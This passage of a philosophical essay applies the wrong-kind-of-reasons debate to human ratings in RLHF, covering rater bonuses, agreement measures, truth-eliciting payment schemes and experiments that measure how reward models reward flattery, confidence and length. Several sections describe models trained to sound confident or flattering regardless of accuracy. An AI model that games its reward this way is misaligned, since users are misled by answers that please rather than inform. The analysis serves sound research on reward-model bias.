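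The sceptics' reply, that a reward isn't really a reason, doesn't work for actions either. Gertken and Kiesewetter imagine a demon who will torture you unless you discuss whether the number of hairs on your head is even. You have an excellent reason to discuss this question, although it isn't worth discussing. They point out that talk show hosts discuss worthless questions for money all the time. Similarly, the bonus is certainly a reason to click on A, even though it may not be a reason to approve of A.

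Heuer disagrees that this makes it a reason of the wrong kind. She thinks actions have wrong-kind reasons only within the fitting-attitude account, and only when the action is a favourable response to something, as protecting a painting can be. If a demon threatens to harm you unless you protect a worthless object, his threat is a wrong-kind reason to protect it. Choosing A could also be a favourable response. But she thinks such a reason is of the wrong kind because it doesn't come from the features that make the object valuable, and an auditor who doesn't yet know what makes a response good can't check whether a reason comes from those features.

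### Knots, chess and forks

Schroeder thinks that wrong-kind reasons arise wherever there is a correct way to do something, whether or not it involves an attitude. Suppose a millionaire offers you thousands of dollars to leave one rope lying across another instead of tying them together. Or suppose terrorists will torture your family unless you botch a winning chess endgame, or subversives will give vast sums to your favourite charities if you put the salad forks next to the soup spoons at a White House state dinner. You may have very good reason to do what these people ask, but it still isn't the correct way to tie a knot, win the endgame or set the table.

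He then asks who has these reasons. Some wrong-kind reasons apply to too few people. The millionaire's offer gives you a reason to leave the ropes alone, but it gives no reason to anyone else who is tying a knot. Moral reasons apply to too many people. If it is wrong to laugh at a certain joke, everyone has a reason not to laugh, including people who have no interest in judging jokes.

He therefore defines the right-kind reasons for an activity as those that everyone engaged in it necessarily has, just because they are engaged in it. The correct way to do something is whatever these reasons favour on balance.

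The word "necessarily" excludes incentives that everyone engaged in the activity merely happens to share. If only one person ever sets the table for state dinners, and terrorists threaten her, then everyone engaged in the activity has a reason to misplace the forks. But someone could set the table without being threatened, so the threat is still the wrong kind of reason. The words "just because" exclude general moral reasons, since people have those whether or not they engage in the activity.

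Schroeder uses the example of tying a knot to show where shared reasons come from. You aren't tying a knot unless you are trying, at least a little, to make the ropes hold together. Anyone with that aim has a reason not to leave one rope lying across the other, because they won't hold together that way.

The activity doesn't have to be a good one. Someone shopping for an assassin has reason to choose the one who is best at killing people and getting away with it. There are also moral reasons to hire a less effective assassin or, better still, to hire nobody. But those reasons apply whether or not you are shopping for an assassin, so they don't make the less effective one a better assassin.

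### Whether attitudes have shared reasons

Schroeder also wants his definition to cover attitudes, and critics have attacked this extension. In *Schroeder on the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem for Attitudes*, Sharadin says that the account succeeds only if everyone who has a given attitude shares a set of reasons just because they have it, and these reasons are the same as the right-kind reasons. Schroeder suggests two ways to show this for admiration, and Sharadin argues that neither works.

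Schroeder suggests that we tend to imitate people we admire, so anyone who admires people has reason to admire only those it wouldn't be bad to imitate. Sharadin replies that admiration doesn't have to lead to imitation. You can admire people who devote their lives to reducing hunger and disease without trying to be like them.

Schroeder also suggests that admiring someone represents her as being a certain way, and that we have a standing reason not to represent things falsely. Sharadin points out that this gives us reasons only *against* admiring people. It explains why we shouldn't admire someone who lacks courage, but not why courage is a reason to admire someone who has it. We could add a standing reason to represent things truly, but then everyone would have some reason to learn all the names and numbers in the phone book. Schroeder could say that this reason exists but is very weak.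 Sharadin replies that the reasons for admiring brave people would then be very weak too.

Sharadin has a further objection to the repaired version. Perhaps you can't admire someone without regarding her as responsible for her actions. The fact that she is a human adult is evidence that she is responsible, so the repaired version would count that fact as a right-kind reason to admire her, which it clearly isn't.

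These objections do not affect what the account says about actions. Sharadin limits his criticism to attitudes, and choosing between two responses is an action people take with an aim.

Gertken and Kiesewetter question how much the account explains. They note that it has to cover actions only if one wants to explain every standard of correctness in terms of reasons, which a defender of the fitting-attitude account needn't do. Schroeder admits that he hasn't said exactly who counts as engaged in an activity, and that he can't yet explain why admiring someone for money is so hard when leaving a rope on the ground for money is easy. He conjectures that anyone who admires a person is necessarily engaged in admiring, whereas someone who lays one rope across another may not be tying a knot. Clicking is like laying down the rope, because a rater who clicks on A may be comparing two responses, earning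 a bonus or finishing her shift.

### What the instructions ask for

Schroeder remarks that activities are easy to come by and that each has its own standard. In his chess example, moving your rook to the third rank is the wrong way to win the endgame but the right way to lose on purpose. Similarly, guessing what the majority will choose is a bad way to find the more accurate response but a good way to earn the bonus. To apply his definition to ratings, an auditor first has to decide which activity counts, and the developer's instructions are the obvious guide.

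Suppose the instructions in the bonus case say "Choose the more accurate response." Anyone trying to do this has a reason to choose a response that gets the facts right. The bonus isn't a reason of this kind, even if the company offers it to every rater it employs, because people could do the same task for a flat fee. So the test classifies both reasons correctly without relying on the rater's approval.

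If raters are told instead to "Choose the response that most people would prefer", a rater's expectation that most people will choose A becomes a right-kind reason to choose it, though the money still isn't. If they are told only to "Choose the response you prefer", following the instructions may give raters hardly any reasons in common. Schroeder accepts that some activities have no shared reasons and so no standard of correctness.

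With the offensive joke, suppose the instructions ask which joke is funnier. The rater thinks it would be wrong to laugh at A, but she would have that reason even if she weren't comparing jokes, so it is of the wrong kind. This agrees with Jacobson. Gaut can still reply that cruelty makes a joke less funny, in which case anyone comparing jokes for funniness has a reason to count it against A. The definition excludes the moral reason not to laugh, but it doesn't settle what makes something funny. (It excludes the plea on similar grounds, because everyone has a reason to spare people pain.)

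Suppose raters are instructed not to choose jokes that demean people. A's cruelty is then a reason for every rater to choose B. But decent people already had a moral reason to avoid spreading cruel jokes, so it isn't clear that raters have this reason *just because* they are rating. On a strict reading, the test would exclude a reason given in the instructions. A sensible fix is to accept a reason if the activity would be enough to provide it, even when morality provides a similar one.

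The test can also separate flattery from comfort. Schroeder suggests that what is good for a person depends on the reasons shared by everyone looking out for that person. He uses this to set aside bias about when pain happens. You might rationally prefer a slightly worse pain next month to a milder one today, but your mother has no reason to share that preference on your behalf. A developer could tell raters to choose as someone looking out for the user would. Such a person would want the bereaved user to feel consoled and the story writer to hear that her ending makes no sense.

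This works only if we can say what looking out for someone involves without defining it as wanting what is good for her, and Schroeder leaves open whether we can. The auditor also still doesn't know whether a particular rater was following the instructions.

### Agreement between raters

Raters can share a reason to choose a response without agreeing on which one to choose. This matters because developers can't observe whether raters have the right reasons, and might check whether they agree instead. Suppose ten raters see the question about Everest. Nine remember from school that water boils at 100 °C and choose B, while one knows about the effect of altitude and chooses A. All ten have the same reason to choose A, because it is accurate and they are trying to choose the accurate response, but nine don't realize that it's accurate. If developers discard ratings that disagree with the majority,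 they will discard the only correct one.

Raters can also agree for the wrong reasons. Suppose 100 raters would split evenly between A and B if they answered honestly, giving a reward difference of zero. The company then offers a bonus for matching the majority, and 95 raters choose A because it is longer. The reward difference rises to ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, although no rater thinks better of A than before.

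Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. A common measure called Cohen's kappa takes the observed rate of agreement, subtracts the rate expected by chance, and divides the result by the most it could have been:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two raters always choose the longer response, which they can do without reading either one. If the longer response appears on the left half the time, chance would produce agreement on half the pairs. The raters agree on every pair, so κ = (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1, the highest possible score.

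Agreement is useful when raters are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If each of five raters has a 70% chance of choosing the better response, the majority will choose it about 84% of the time. But if a common misconception reduces each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time. Adding raters makes the majority more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second.

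Heuer gives a similar example of evidence. A doctor who can't examine a patient's liver prescribes treatment because his skin has changed colour in a way typical of liver disease. This is reasonable, but the colour itself isn't bad for the patient, and something other than liver disease may have caused it. Agreement among raters can likewise be a sign that a response is good, but a developer needs some idea of what caused the agreement.

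One way to find out is to include some pairs that experts have already checked. If raters agree with each other but not with the experts, they probably share a mistake or an incentive. This helps only with questions that experts can settle. The checked pairs also need to look like the others, or raters will take more care over them.

### Paying for honest ratings

A company that wants to pay for good work usually can't check every rating, so it might reward raters for agreeing. Economists have designed payments that use other raters' answers without encouraging people to guess the majority. In peer prediction, proposed by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser in 2005, the company treats each rating as a forecast of what another rater will say.

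Suppose raters compare a long response with a short one. When one rater prefers the long response, there is an 80% chance that another does too. When she prefers the short one, there is still a 60% chance that the other prefers the long one. If the company pays £1 for a match, a rater who prefers the short response expects 40p for saying so and 60p for lying.

Under peer prediction, the company instead converts her answer into a forecast. If she chooses the long response, it forecasts an 80% chance that the other rater will choose it, and if she chooses the short one, it forecasts 60%. It then pays her £1 minus the square of the forecast's error. A rater who prefers the short response believes that the true chance is 60%, so she expects:

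- for choosing the short response: 1 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = £0.76
- for choosing the long response: 1 − (0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8²) = £0.72

Honesty now pays 4p more than lying. The same is true for a rater who prefers the long response: she expects 84p if she says so and 80p otherwise. The squared error is lowest on average when the forecast matches the rater's belief, and she gets that forecast by answering honestly.

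This depends on the other raters being honest. If they all choose the long response without reading, she earns 96p by joining them and only 84p by choosing the short one. In this example, three quarters of raters honestly prefer the long response, and an honest pool earns an average of 82p per rating. The raters would therefore all earn more if none of them read the responses and they all chose the long one. Even if everyone else is honest, a rater who always picks the long response without reading expects 81p, only a penny less than she would get by reading both. The company could widen that gap by multiplying all the payments, but this would be an expensive way to get a little attention from raters.

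The company also has to know the percentages in advance. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each rater to predict what share of the others will choose each response. Her own choice earns a score equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 30% of a large pool choose the correct answer about Everest and 70% choose the wrong one, but every rater predicts a split of 20% to 80%. The correct answer scores ln(30/20) ≈ 0.41, and the wrong one scores ln(70/80) ≈ −0.13. The minority scores higher because its answer is more common than the pool predicted. In Prelec's model, raters can expect to score higher by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than the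 rest of the pool predicts. As with peer prediction, this assumes the others answer honestly.

In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same comparison to choose an answer rather than to set a payment. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes. But those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg expected many others to get it wrong, so "no" was more popular than people had predicted. A developer could use this to find cases where an informed minority is right, but if the minority is a single rater, the result depends on one vote.

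In *Carrot and Stick* (2024), Yiling Chen, Shi Feng and Fang-Yi Yu designed a payment scheme for comparisons, and they mention RLHF as a use for it. In simplified form, a rater who chooses A over B gains £1 if a second rater prefers some third response C to B, and loses £1 if another rater prefers C to A. If she thinks A is better, she should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A. If she puts those chances at 60% and 40%, she expects to gain 20p by choosing A and to lose 20p by choosing B. If everyone clicks at random, their gains and losses cancel out, so honest raters earn more than lazy ones.

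All these schemes keep the incentive but are designed to make it favour an honest report. The rater may still click for the money, which is a reason of the wrong kind on Schroeder's account, but she earns most by clicking on the response she approves of. The payments don't change why she approves of it. If most raters enjoy flattery, they can honestly report that they prefer the flattering response, and the company will pay them for it.

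## Whether approval survives when the incentive or the response is changed

An honest rating can still depend on something irrelevant. If 70 of 100 raters truthfully prefer a response that opens with a compliment, the developer may want to know how many would prefer it without the compliment. Asking the raters is unreliable, since people often can't say what influenced them. The developer could instead delete the compliment, show the edited response to other raters and compare the results.

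Philosophers have proposed a similar test for reasons. If the demon withdrew his threat, would you still have a reason to want the saucer of mud?

### Supposing the incentive away

The simplest version of the test counts a reason as the right kind only if we would still have it in ideal circumstances, without threats. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject this version in a footnote. A hedonist can have reason to care about things other than pleasure without being threatened, and a demon can offer rewards instead of making threats. The obvious repair is to suppose that the attitude has no effects. They find such a situation hard to imagine, and they think the repair would fail anyway because an attitude can be valuable in itself.

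Their example is the view that only states of mind are valuable for their own sake. On this view, a landscape has no such value, but cherishing it might. You would then have a reason to cherish the landscape even if cherishing it had no effects. This reason would still be of the wrong kind, because it comes from the value of cherishing.

Raters can have reasons like this too. Suppose a rater thinks it is good in itself to be generous about other people's efforts. If that gives her equal reason to approve of responses A and B, it doesn't affect which one she picks. But if she is more generous towards the clumsier response, she may pick the worse one. Changing her pay or telling her that the company will throw her rating away wouldn't change this.

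### Lang's test

Lang (2008), in *The Right Kind of Solution to the Wrong Kind of Reason Problem*, proposes a test that removes only some of an attitude's effects, namely the benefits to us of having it. On his account, a thing X is good if its properties give us reason to favour it and would still do so "in the absence of the benefits to us of having that attitude towards X". The demon's threat doesn't make what he demands we admire good, whether that is the mud, himself or the threat, because we would have no reason to admire it without the protection that admiring it brings. The hedonist's reason to care about freedom for its own sake also fails the test, since it depends on the pleasure that caring brings.

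Lang removes the benefits of the attitude, not the benefits of experiencing the object. The bereaved rater's comfort came from reading response A rather than from approving of it, so her reason passes, which seems right. But the story writer also enjoyed the praise as she read it, so her reason passes too, and the test doesn't separate comfort from flattery.

Lang rejects Philip Stratton-Lake's proposal that right-kind reasons are neither instrumental nor derived from other reasons. On this proposal, your reason to admire the demon doesn't count because it derives entirely from your reason to avoid pain. Lang replies with a demon who repents, compensates his victims and protects the innocent from other demons. This demon is now good, partly because of the good effects of his reform, and a ban on derived reasons would wrongly exclude those effects. Lang's own test counts these effects because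 they don't depend on anyone's admiring him. An AI response can be good for the same sort of reason, as when the answer "about 70 °C" helps a climber cook her rice whether or not a rater approves of it.

Lang's test also accepts the person who is more admirable for not caring about admiration, whom Olson's test excluded. The person who responds to love with love is a harder case, since being loved back is a benefit of loving her. Lang answers that falling in love with her may well benefit you, but valuing her disinterestedly, for what she is like, probably won't, and that only the second attitude is relevant to her value.

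### Benefits to other people

Rowland's *Wrong Kind of Reasons and Consequences* describes three more demons that Olson used to reply to Lang. Each threatens to do something if you don't admire him. The first will punish other people. The second will create new people and make them suffer. The third will make the world less beautiful and erase everyone's memory of how it used to look, so that nobody is worse off. Your reason to admire each demon doesn't depend on any benefit to you. In the second case, admiring him doesn't benefit anyone else either, because the people who would have suffered are never created. Lang's test therefore implies that all three demons are good.

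The plea at the end of response A is a version of the first demon case, because the rater would have the same reason to spare the response's author even if the rater gained nothing from it. So Lang's test gets one of the agreed cases wrong.

Rowland's solution is to count a reason as the right kind only if we have it whatever the "additional consequences" of favouring the thing may be. These are the consequences that would not have come about without the attitude. If you admire the demon, he spares his victims, and he would not have spared them otherwise. That two plus two is four also follows from your admiring him, in the logician's sense, but it would have been true anyway. All of Olson's demons now fail the test, and so does the plea. (Rowland is the Cosker-Rowland whose later version refers to the consequences of a particular person's attitude.)

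Taken literally, this definition may also cover attitudes that are valuable in themselves. If you cherish the landscape, then somebody cherishes it, which might not have been true otherwise. On this reading, the existence of a valuable attitude is an additional consequence, and the reason it provides is of the wrong kind. Rowland doesn't discuss this case, and it stretches the ordinary meaning of "consequence".

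### An objection from consequentialists

John Brunero objected to Lang on different grounds. Suppose pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake, and we have reason to aim at promoting it only because aiming at it makes us more likely to succeed. If aiming no longer helped, we would have no reason to aim. Lang's test then seems to imply that pleasure isn't good.

Rowland answers that pleasure gives us other reasons, such as reasons to desire it and to wish that other people had it, and that these don't depend on any benefit. A consequentialist could insist that we have reason to desire something only if the desire itself has good consequences. Rowland finds this implausible, because someone under torture has a reason to want the pain to stop even if wanting it won't help. Explaining all reasons by good consequences also conflicts with the fitting-attitude account from the start, because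 it explains reasons in terms of value, while the fitting-attitude account explains value in terms of reasons.

Samuelsson (2013), in *The Right Version of ‘the Right Kind of Solution’*, grants that Olson and Brunero found serious flaws in Lang's proposal but argues that a similar test can avoid them. Gertken and Kiesewetter group his version with Rowland's because both refer to an attitude's consequences in general, while Lang refers only to its benefits. Samuelsson takes the consequentialist more seriously than Rowland does. He thinks a consequentialist needn't say that we have reason to have an attitude that wouldn't help bring about anything valuable. He therefore wants to define value by reasons for favourable *responses*, which can include actions as well as attitudes.

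Rowland argues that this satisfies the consequentialist only if the responses are all actions, and that value can't depend on reasons for action alone. A world that nobody can reach might contain a single creature that feels pleasure and can't do anything. A hedonist will say that its pleasure is good. But nobody can protect or increase the pleasure, so nobody has any reason to act, and we can only be glad about it.

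A test that removes consequences works badly on clicks, even though clicking on A is an action and so might seem to suit Samuelsson's move. Suppose a rater clicks on the accurate answer because she wants the company's model to become more accurate. If her click had no consequences, she would have no reason to click on either response, so accuracy would fail the test along with the bonus. One solution is to apply the test to her approval, since an accurate answer to a factual question deserves approval even if nobody ever uses her rating. Another is to remove the payment and keep the effect on training, but then someone has to decide which consequences of a click are legitimate.

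### Changing the rater's situation or the text

These tests are about whether a person would still have a *reason* to favour something, but a developer can only observe whether people still choose it. If the company cancels the bonus, A's accuracy is still a good reason to pick A, even if the raters lose interest and click at random. So an experiment can show what influences raters, but someone still has to judge whether it should influence them.

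The developer can keep both responses the same and change something about the rater's situation, such as her pay or what she has been told. Or she can keep the situation the same and change one feature of response A, leaving B and the rest of A alone. In either experiment she divides raters into two groups at random and calculates

effect = P(rater picks A, with the change) − P(rater picks A, without it)

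In the earlier example, a bonus for matching the majority raised A's share of the choices from 50% to 95%, so the effect of the bonus is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45.

Now suppose that the developer adds a flattering opening to A, and the share of raters who pick it rises from 50% to 62%. The effect is 0.12. An even split gives a reward difference of zero, and the new difference is

ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49

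A reward model that fits these choices will score the flattering version of A about 0.49 higher than the plain one. If the model has learned to add the same amount to any response with a flattering opening, the effect on raters' choices will depend on how strongly they already prefer one response. When the responses are evenly matched, adding 0.49 raises the share of raters who pick the flattering one by 12 percentage points, from 50% to 62%. When 80% of raters would pick a response without flattery, the reward difference is already ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Adding 0.49 gives 1.88, which corresponds to 87%, an increase of only about 7 points.

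The number of raters also matters. With 100 in each group, a 12-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 26, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each group, the interval is about 8 to 16.

The effect is also an average. The flattery may have won over 12 raters in 100 and put nobody off, or it may have won over 31 and annoyed 19 others into choosing B. The developer can't tell which from the totals, and she can't identify the raters it influenced, because each saw only one version.

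For the tired rater, the developer can swap the order of the responses. If raters pick whichever comes first, the swap will reverse their choices. For the plea, she can delete the final sentence, or she can leave it in and tell some raters that no author exists and no score will hurt anyone. The second version keeps the text constant, so it separates the effect of the threatened harm from any charm in the plea's wording. If raters are doing their job, changing "about 70 °C" to "about 100 °C" in the Everest answer should have a large effect, because people who know the answer should stop choosing it.

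The cruel joke is hard to test this way because its cruelty may be part of what makes it funny. If the developer rewrites it so that nobody is humiliated, it may no longer be funny, and raters who then prefer B might be responding to the loss of either the cruelty or the humour.

Sometimes nobody can remove the incentive either. Lang considers a demon who exists and makes his threat in every possible situation, which leaves no situation without the threat in which to apply the test. Lang says this means only that the test gives no grounds for calling the demon good, not that he is good. A developer who can't test a rating still has to decide whether to keep it or throw it away.

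### Changing what raters believe

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) changed what people believed about the system they were helping to train. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one video in each pair showed faster driving that left less room for mistakes. First, one group watched a video in which the car obeyed the rules and overtook safely. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video.

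Each group ended up with 46 people. The researchers averaged each person's answers, using only those the person was extremely confident about. People who had watched the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015). The difference, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.31. Cliff's delta compares every person in one group with every person in the other. It is the share of these pairs in which the person who saw the crashes was more cautious, minus the share in which the person who saw the good driving was. A value of 1 would mean that everyone who saw the crashes was more cautious than everyone who saw the good driving, and 0 would mean no overall difference. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video.

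The result is suggestive but not strong. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the data-quality checks, which included attention questions asked after the introductory videos. If the crash video affected who passed or who felt confident, that could explain part of the difference. The video might also have made people think about accidents in general without lowering their opinion of this car. However, people who saw the crashes wrote more negative comments about the car's abilities, according to GPT-4's ratings.

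Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters *should* take the car's abilities into account. If so, the effect is not necessarily a bias, even though the participants' preferences changed while the driving they were comparing stayed the same. Suppose a short road runs along a cliff and a longer one stays well away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. But if the car will only learn to imitate the driving roughly, rewarding the short road may teach it to go over the edge.

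The test used simulated raters and an agent that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When the agent never moved at random, it averaged 7.92 points after training by raters who knew this, and 3.47 after training by raters who assumed it moved at random half the time. When it did move at random half the time, it averaged −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who assumed it never moved at random. But when it moved at random a tenth of the time, it did best with raters who wrongly assumed it never did.

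Whether the crash video misled the participants therefore depends on what they were trying to do. A crash in another video is irrelevant to which video shows better driving, but it is evidence about which driving this car should learn. Participants were told that their preferences would be used to improve a self-driving car, which suggests that they were choosing what the car should learn. On Schroeder's account, this makes the car's clumsiness a right-kind reason, because anyone trying to teach the car has that reason. Rowland's test seems too strict here. Applied to the choice itself, it makes the clumsiness a wrong-kind reason, because that reason depends on what the car will do as a result of the choice.

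### Measuring what a reward model rewards

A developer can also examine the reward model trained on the raters' judgments instead of the raters themselves. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this with a public set of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic and two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier model was trained on three other datasets, and the later one on those three and the Anthropic pairs.

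They first had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response for the presence or absence of 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were *target* features, which the training was meant to teach. The other 17, including eloquence and positive tone, were *spoiler* features, which a reward model might learn by accident. They then fitted an equation of this form to the scores:

reward = baseline for the request + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + error

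Each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's coefficient β, called its imprint, estimates how much higher the model scores a response with that feature than one without it, when the other listed features are equal. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the earlier model and 2.09 in the later one. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, which is still considerable. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an advantage of 0.81 means a predicted 69% chance that a rater picks the eloquent response over an otherwise equal one.

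An imprint isn't an effect in the sense defined above, because nobody changed any of the responses. Eloquent responses may differ from clumsy ones in ways that the 19 features don't cover. If they tend to be better organised, for instance, the equation's estimate for eloquence will include some of the value of good organisation.

Revel and colleagues used a second language model to rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, changing the style but keeping the meaning. They looked at pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of the original pairs and 71% of the rewritten ones. Of the features they tracked, only changes in positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When the response that people had preferred became less positive, the odds that the model stopped agreeing with them rose by a factor of 1.13. This small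 increase would raise a 10% risk to about 11%.

A language model rarely changes just one thing when it rewrites a response. If asked to remove a compliment, it may also tidy the grammar. To correct for this, David Reber, Sean Richardson and colleagues propose rewriting twice in *RATE* (2024). Suppose a flattering response scores 3.0, a version with the flattery removed scores 2.2, and a rewrite of that version with the flattery put back scores 2.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that flattery adds 0.8 to the score, but only one of those texts has been rewritten. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.4, which is a fairer estimate if the model makes similar incidental changes each time.

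Developers can use edited pairs for training as well as for measurement. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Pragya Srivastava, Harman Singh and colleagues had a language model list the qualities that make a response good, and edited responses to make them better or worse in one quality at a time. They also created pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant ways and trained the reward model to treat them as ties. This improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with agreed answers. They didn't have to list the irrelevant features, but they relied on a language model to identify the merits.

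### How much the auditor has to know

An experiment can show that a compliment raises approval by 12 points, but it can't show that the compliment doesn't make the response better. The correct figure in the Everest answer also raises approval, and nobody would want to remove it. Someone still has to decide which effects are mistakes, and this seems to bring back the circularity that a test was supposed to avoid.

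Lang faces a similar worry about his own proposal. He thinks he has solved the sorting problem, his name for the task of separating the two kinds of reason in the account's own terms. The other problem, which he calls the directionality problem, is that philosophers seem to start from their opinions about which things are good and adjust the theory to fit. If so, value is explaining reasons and not the other way round. His preferred answer is that we can think about reasons directly. We don't need a list of admirable beings to see that a demon's threat has no bearing on whether the demon is admirable.

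A similar answer works for ratings. An auditor can see that a bonus has no bearing on the boiling point without knowing what the boiling point is. She can also be sure, without knowing the correct answer to a question, that a response doesn't become more accurate by opening with a claim that the question is brilliant.

The auditor can then use the measured effect of flattery to learn about the responses themselves. Suppose 70% of raters pick a flattering response A over B, which gives a reward difference of 0.85. If the flattery is worth 0.49, subtracting it leaves about 0.36, which predicts that 59% of raters would pick A without the flattery. So A still seems to have something else in its favour, and the auditor has learned this without judging the pair herself. The subtraction assumes that flattery adds the same amount here as it did in the experiment. If it doesn't, she can show new raters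 the pair with the flattery edited out.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen might object that "compliments don't make an answer more accurate" is already an opinion about value. This objection would be serious if the auditor were defining what a good response is, but she is only cleaning up data. For that, she can rely on general knowledge of what makes answers good, as long as she doesn't need to judge each pair.

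How much general knowledge she needs depends on what she changes.

| What the auditor changes | What she needs to know to call the effect a mistake |
|---|---|
| The order of the responses on the screen | That the user never sees this order |
| The rater's bonus | That the bonus doesn't alter the text |
| A compliment at the start of a factual answer | What the user asked for |
| The eloquence of an explanation | How much good writing matters for this request |
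| The cruelty of a joke | Whether cruelty makes a joke worse |

The first two rows can be judged with almost no view about what makes a response good. A user receives one response, without the rater's screen or pay, so the order of the responses and the rater's bonus can't make that response better for the user. They could still be evidence of quality, as a reliable model's name is, but the developer can rule this out by randomizing both.

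However, an effect found through random assignment doesn't always show that raters made a mistake. Suppose the developer adds a reference to a textbook to half the copies of an answer, and raters pick those copies more often. The reference is no evidence that the answer is reliable, because the developer chose the copies at random. But the raters don't know that, and in ordinary life an answer that names its source may well be more reliable. Their choice was sensible, even though the developer misled them. The effect still matters because a model trained on their choices could learn to add references that support nothing.

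Deciding whether eloquence should count in a response's favour requires a view about what makes a response good, and *SEAL* shows how hard it is to avoid taking one. Revel and colleagues class eloquence as a spoiler, but they also include it among the desirable traits that the later reward model rewards. They class privacy violations as spoilers too, yet treat the model's penalty for them as an improvement. They acknowledge that they have no systematic way to identify spoilers and that the right list may vary with the context. They also warn of circularity when one language model's labels are used to judge another.

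The developer could also try to settle the question about eloquence by experiment. She could give some users plain instructions for repairing a bicycle and others eloquent ones, then count how many in each group end up with a working bicycle. If the eloquent version does no better, she has some reason to think raters were mistaken to prefer it. She no longer has to rely on her own taste in prose, but she does have to decide that a working bicycle is what counts, and a user who wanted something pleasant to read might disagree.

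## Flattery, length and confidence as features of the response

Most of the features that researchers suspect of distorting ratings are part of the response's text, including eloquence, compliments, agreement with the user, a confident tone and extra length. Raters are not paid to favor these features. If a rater picks response A because it sounds confident, her reason is a fact about A, so it is object-given on Parfit's distinction. An auditor who checks only where her reason comes from will accept it.

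The demon and the bonus are therefore poor models for much of what goes wrong in ratings. A rater who picks A for its confident tone may be trying hard to find the accurate response but going about it badly, while a rater who picks A for a bonus isn't trying to find the better response.

### Bad reasons of the right kind

Hieronymi allows for this in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*. For her, your constitutive reasons for a belief include considerations that you wrongly *take* to bear on whether it is true. If you conclude that the butler is guilty because he looks nervous, his nervousness is the right kind of reason for your belief, though it may be a bad one. You can be wrong about the facts, about whether a fact bears on the question, or about whether it settles the question.

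Suppose the form asks which response is more accurate. The rater might believe that A cites a real study when the model invented it, which is a mistake of fact. She might mistake a confident tone for a sign of accuracy. Or she might correctly notice that A shows its working, but decide too quickly that A must be right. Hieronymi adds that any of these mistakes can be reasonable or unreasonable.

A rater can also avoid all of these mistakes but answer a different question. The story writer is asked which response criticises her story better, but without noticing, she decides which one she enjoyed more. A's praise is relevant to that question and enough to answer it, and she is right that she enjoyed A more.

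A bad rating can come from an extrinsic reason, a mistake about the right question, or a good answer to the wrong question, and each fault needs a different remedy. Paying a flat fee removes the bonus but doesn't help a rater who confuses confidence with knowledge. That rater needs more time, better information or a way to check the response. The story writer could check every sentence of A and still rate it on how much she enjoyed it, so the developer needs to give her a clearer question or find a different rater.

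Hieronymi doubts that her distinction can explain what value is, because someone can have only reasons of the right kind and still value the wrong things. Similarly, a developer could remove every extrinsic reason from her data and still train a model on raters' sincere mistakes.

### Confidence and length

Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo gave early evidence of such mistakes in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They prompted language models to answer in more and less assertive styles, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Judged against expert annotations, the crowdworkers were more likely to miss factual errors in the assertive answers. The finding is about human readers, so it matters less that the models are long out of date.

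Trusting a confident tone can be reasonable, since people who sound sure often do know what they are talking about. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and sounds confident in 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The chance that a confident answer is correct is then

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

so its tone is useful evidence. Now suppose the developer trains the model on ratings that favour confidence, until it sounds confident in 95% of its answers, right or wrong. A confident answer is now correct only 60% of the time, the same as any other answer. The raters' reason for trusting the tone was a good one, and their own ratings helped to make it a bad one.

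Longer answers also tend to win comparisons. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal, Tanya Goyal and colleagues trained chat models with a reward based only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement they got from ordinary RLHF, though they measured that improvement with a language model in place of human raters.

The best-known estimate of how length and formatting affect human votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, alongside the strength of each model. The coefficient for a difference of one standard deviation in relative length was about 0.25, while those for lists, headings and bold type were each about 0.03 or less. If two models are equally strong, a length difference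 of that size gives the longer answer about 56% of the votes.

We can't tell from this figure why people vote for longer answers. The extra text may contain something the user needed, which is a good reason. Voters may take length as a sign of care, which is a mistake if the model pads its answers. Or they may just be judging which answer looks like more work. Testing a pair of answers in which one has been lengthened without adding information would rule out the good reason, but it wouldn't distinguish between the other two.

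### When the rater can't see what matters

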